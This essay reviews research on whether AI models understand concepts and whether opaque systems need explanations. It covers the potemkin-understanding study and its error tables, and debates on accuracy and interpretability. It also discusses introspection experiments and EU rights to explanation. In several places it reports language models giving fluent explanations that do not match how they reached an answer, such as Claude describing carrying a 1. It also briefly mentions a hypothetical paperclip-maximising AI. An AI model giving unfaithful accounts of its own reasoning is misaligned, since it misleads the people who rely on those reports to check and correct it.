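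Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 to every valid use of the concept and 0 to every invalid one. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if:

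f(x) = f*(x) for every question x in S, but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some question outside S

For example, suppose the only mistake people make about haiku is thinking the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. An exam can then find everyone who is confused by asking for a definition. But a model might give the correct definition and still accept a poem with nine syllables in that line. The exam can't rule this out, because its designers assumed that anyone taking it would make only the mistake people make.

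The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example and when asked to edit one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time, which the researchers report as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

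Two automatic tests checked whether models' judgments were consistent with their own earlier output. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. In the other, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, gave correct and slightly incorrect answers to them, and graded those answers. The table converts the results to ordinary error rates.

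| Model | Wrong about whether something is an example | Disagreed with itself about its own example | Graded its own answer unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | Not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

The two automatic tests rank the same models very differently. Gemini was nearly always consistent about its own examples but had the worst grading result of the models in the table, while GPT-4o and Claude did comparatively badly on the first test and well on the second. The tests are therefore unlikely to measure a single underlying lack of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the grading result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses any mistake that a model wrongly marks as correct. But an ambiguous question or a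 slip can produce a disagreement without any misunderstanding.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a measured comparison with people. Many students can also recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the models made mistakes no one who understood the concept would make, and they give examples, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. Some of the tasks also required judgment, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias.

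They also consider the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test. When models also had to classify several examples correctly, their results on further questions improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who gets each question right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

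The basic argument is still a good reason not to treat a model's fluent definition as we would a student's. Raina and colleagues likewise found GPT-5.4 better at setting out the steps of a legal test than at deciding cases. But the models in the potemkin study all date from early 2025 or before, so current models may have far lower error rates. A fair test would give a current model and a group of people the same definition and application tasks, then compare how often each could explain a concept but not use it.

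## Does an unfamiliar strategy matter if the answers are right?

A patient with pneumonia may care much more about getting the right treatment than about how a computer chose it. Some philosophers similarly think that people can do without explanations from AI systems that are reliable enough. Others reply that people are owed reasons for important decisions, or that a system's answers can't stay reliable for long if nobody knows how it reaches them.

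### When accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, treats this as one of the main arguments against requiring AI to be explainable. London points out that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop it returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

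Using a simpler system harms patients if it is less accurate. Suppose an opaque network detects 95% of cancers and a system that doctors can follow step by step detects 90%. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the simpler system would miss 50 more. Critics have called a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", but *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) rejects that charge.

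London wants more than a good score on one test. He would limit each system to the task on which it has proved accurate, test it on varied data and in trials against standard care, and keep checking it afterwards.

An accurate prediction can be dangerous when it is used for a different task. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a network predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. Suppose 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. The network's prediction of 5% is accurate under current practice, but if a hospital relied on it to send these patients home, 20% of them would die.

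Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was accurate about one question, and that the mistake would be to use it for another. That is a fair point, but nobody could see the danger until someone noticed what the network had learned about asthma. The same problem arises with the welfare-benefit networks that scored about 99% while ignoring two of the six conditions, and with medical networks that rely on shortcuts. Testing can catch such faults if it includes the right cases, and knowing the system's strategy helps testers choose them.

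According to Buijsman, Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors can trust an opaque system if it is reliable, but they count expert knowledge as well as test scores as evidence of reliability. They would reject a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces even if it did well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality. This objection is partly about the program's strategy.

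### Do people know their own reasons?

Another defence of opaque AI is that people are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. They cite a British parliamentary committee that wanted to rule out AI systems that substantially affect people's lives unless the systems could fully explain their decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep networks.

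We don't expect people to explain their decisions by describing what happens in their brains. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, nobody also wants an account of her brain activity. Judges do have to give reasons, but appeal courts rarely overturn their views on whether a witness was believable. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may also search for a precedent to support it. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want machines to give the kind of reasons that people give, such as which factors counted most or what change would have led to a different decision. They support a right to explanation, but think a description of a network's internal workings would usually be too long and technical to help.

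Psychology research gives this argument some support. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

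In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to influence later answers. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, these pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

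Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thinking. Such explanations are right when the real cause is obvious. Claude may have made a similar error when it said it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%.

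Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the wrong face, such as liking a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. A language model can similarly give a fluent argument for an answer it reached in some other way. In both cases, a listener couldn't detect the problem from the explanation alone.

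These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some of the explanations for swapped faces weren't invented, because they described the face the participant had really chosen. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to tell us.

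More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options with several features, as one does when renting a home, and then reported how they had decided. The researchers inferred each person's actual method from their pattern of choices. People often described their method correctly, and did so better than well-informed observers. Observers can make plausible guesses too, so people must have known something more about their own decisions.

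### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that people and networks are equally opaque, it might not be reasonable to trust them equally. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human thinking, though hidden, is fairly stable, similar from one person to the next, and safe in ways we can't assume of AI. People have had thousands of years to learn how other people go wrong, while AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data.

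Hill's main example is a hypothetical AI that destroys humanity to make paper clips, but ordinary errors illustrate the point just as well. A tired or prejudiced birdwatcher might misidentify a bird, but not because of invisible traces of JPEG compression, which misled some prototype networks. Appeals, second opinions and conflict-of-interest rules exist to deal with human failings, so they may not catch errors that no person would make.

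Familiar failings can still do great harm. Racial prejudice is stable and widespread, and Zerilli and colleagues reasonably point out that it can be easier to correct a network's training data than a person's prejudices. Hill worries that a network might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. His argument is a good reason to test AI more strictly than people, but it doesn't show that an explanation would reveal the discrimination, and an unfaithful explanation could hide it.

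*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) adds that we can inspect and redesign a machine in ways that we can't with a brain. It discusses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. Because of a faulty sensor, the Boeing 737 Max's automatic stability system pushed the nose down. The design depended too heavily on that one sensor. Engineers wouldn't learn this from the sort of reason a person might give, such as that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this.

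The aircraft's system was not a deep network, and finding the equivalent fault in a network can be much harder. But researchers can run the same network thousands of times with small changes to its input, or replace some of its activations, which they can't do with a judge. Our inability to check people as thoroughly is a poor reason not to check a machine when we can do so with reasonable effort.

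Zerilli and colleagues would apply stricter standards to an algorithm that may affect millions of people, just as they would to a supreme court with similar reach. They also accept that a higher standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Their position is therefore less permissive than the phrase "double standard" suggests.

### Simpler models or different jobs

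Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view to London in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), which recommends models that people can understand directly. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests about as accurately. A defendant can check each rule and see whether the court entered the wrong number of offences. The rules can still be unfair, but people can see them and argue about them.

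Buijsman cites four studies that failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the loss of accuracy that London imagines won't always occur. But Rudin's advice is easier to follow with a short list of facts than with photographs or long documents. Even prototype networks rely on an ordinary deep network to measure how similar images are.

Buijsman's own argument begins from London's concern with results. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so what matters is how accurate the person and the system are together. In a simple case, this is:

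final accuracy = (system's accuracy × share of its right answers the person accepts) + (system's error rate × share of its errors the person corrects)

Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time, and its users accept 90% of its right answers but correct only 10% of its errors. Their final accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. Another system is right only 85% of the time, but its explanations help users accept 95% of its right answers and correct half of its errors. Their final accuracy is 0.8075 + 0.075, or about 88%. If the explanations were merely persuasive, and users still accepted 95% of the right answers but corrected only 5% of the errors, their final accuracy would be 81.5%, slightly worse than with the opaque system.

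People can do worse with a more accurate system. Buijsman cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters helped by a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those helped by one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

It is less clear whether explanations solve this problem. In one study that Buijsman describes, people solved puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after it became less accurate. But Buijsman also cites several experiments in which common kinds of explanation hardly helped, and persuasive explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. Buijsman replies that today's explanations fail to make the systems understandable, so we can learn little from these experiments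 about the effects of real understanding. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because one can blame any failure on a poor explanation.

Buijsman also thinks reasons matter apart from results. Someone who doesn't know why a bank refused them a loan can't easily challenge a mistake or work out how to qualify next time. Publishing the system's goals and error rates would help people object to the system as a whole, but not to a particular decision.

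These arguments don't lead Buijsman to reject opaque AI. The requirement is that people can explain the final decision, and they can often do this if the AI has a different job:

- To help diagnose sepsis, one system suggests possible explanations and further tests, and doctors base the diagnosis on the test results.
- In a Swedish breast screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could send the patient for more tests. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists.
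- A health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims, and an employee decides all the others without its help, so a person can explain every refusal.

This is a sensible way to use a system that nobody fully understands, though it doesn't remove every problem. If only the AI flags a scan, nobody may be able to tell the patient why she has to come back. The sepsis system could also steer doctors away from a test they would otherwise have ordered. An employee who refuses a claim may also be mistaken about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were, but a colleague can check the stated reasons against the claim and the policy, and overturn the refusal if they don't justify it. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results even after accounting for these difficulties, its results give no argument against it.

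### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can be accurate at one task and have a strategy that is little use for anything else. Kepler could describe the orbits of the planets, but Newton's law of gravity explained them and also applied to falling objects and the tides. According to Newton, the force between two objects is:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

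In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would discover something like this. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed little extra training to do this, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got one that bore little resemblance to Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

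The researchers conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for its original task rather than a general law. Their test shows only that the network didn't readily use information about gravity for a new task, not that it contained none. The predicted orbits are no less accurate for this, and someone who wants only the next position of a planet in a familiar kind of solar system may have no reason to care. But it would be a mistake to infer from those predictions that the network could calculate the force on a spacecraft, just as it would be to use the pneumonia network to decide who needs intensive care.

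### Learning from an unfamiliar strategy

An unfamiliar strategy can also be better than ours, so forcing a network to reason as people do might discard something useful. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people could learn. They searched its latent space for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker alternatives. They kept the directions that were uncommon in human games and helped another network choose better moves. Testing them on another network matters because a pattern in the activations might be meaningless or impossible to learn from.

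They then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at first. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions. The players also learned from examples, so they may not have understood the concepts the way AlphaZero used them.

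Chess is unusually well suited to such an experiment because a strong program can check whether a surprising move works. It would be much harder to tell whether a network's unfamiliar way of assessing asylum claims was an insight or a shortcut.

### What European law requires

Zerilli and colleagues note that Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. When they wrote, it was unclear how much detail this required.

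The EU's Court of Justice gave a clearer answer on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

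A plausible but unfaithful explanation should fail this test, because it would not describe the procedure the company applied. But the explanation doesn't have to cover everything inside the system. If a company says the customer would have passed with an income €200 higher, an expert can check this by changing the income and running the system again. A customer who has only the explanation can't, so a false one could easily go unchallenged.

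Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system to explain clearly what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were.

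Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the first of them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its own date may not have changed. But the right it grants depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so people may not be able to use it much before the postponed rules apply.

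Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation, so an employer who invented the main elements of a decision would not comply. But the article sets no test for whether an explanation is faithful to the system's computation, and an employer might comply without knowing how the system reached its score. A recruiter could honestly say that the system ranked an applicant low and that the applicant's lack of experience decided the matter. If the low ranking had influenced the recruiter more than they realised, the explanation would be sincere but wrong, and examining the AI system would not reveal the mistake.
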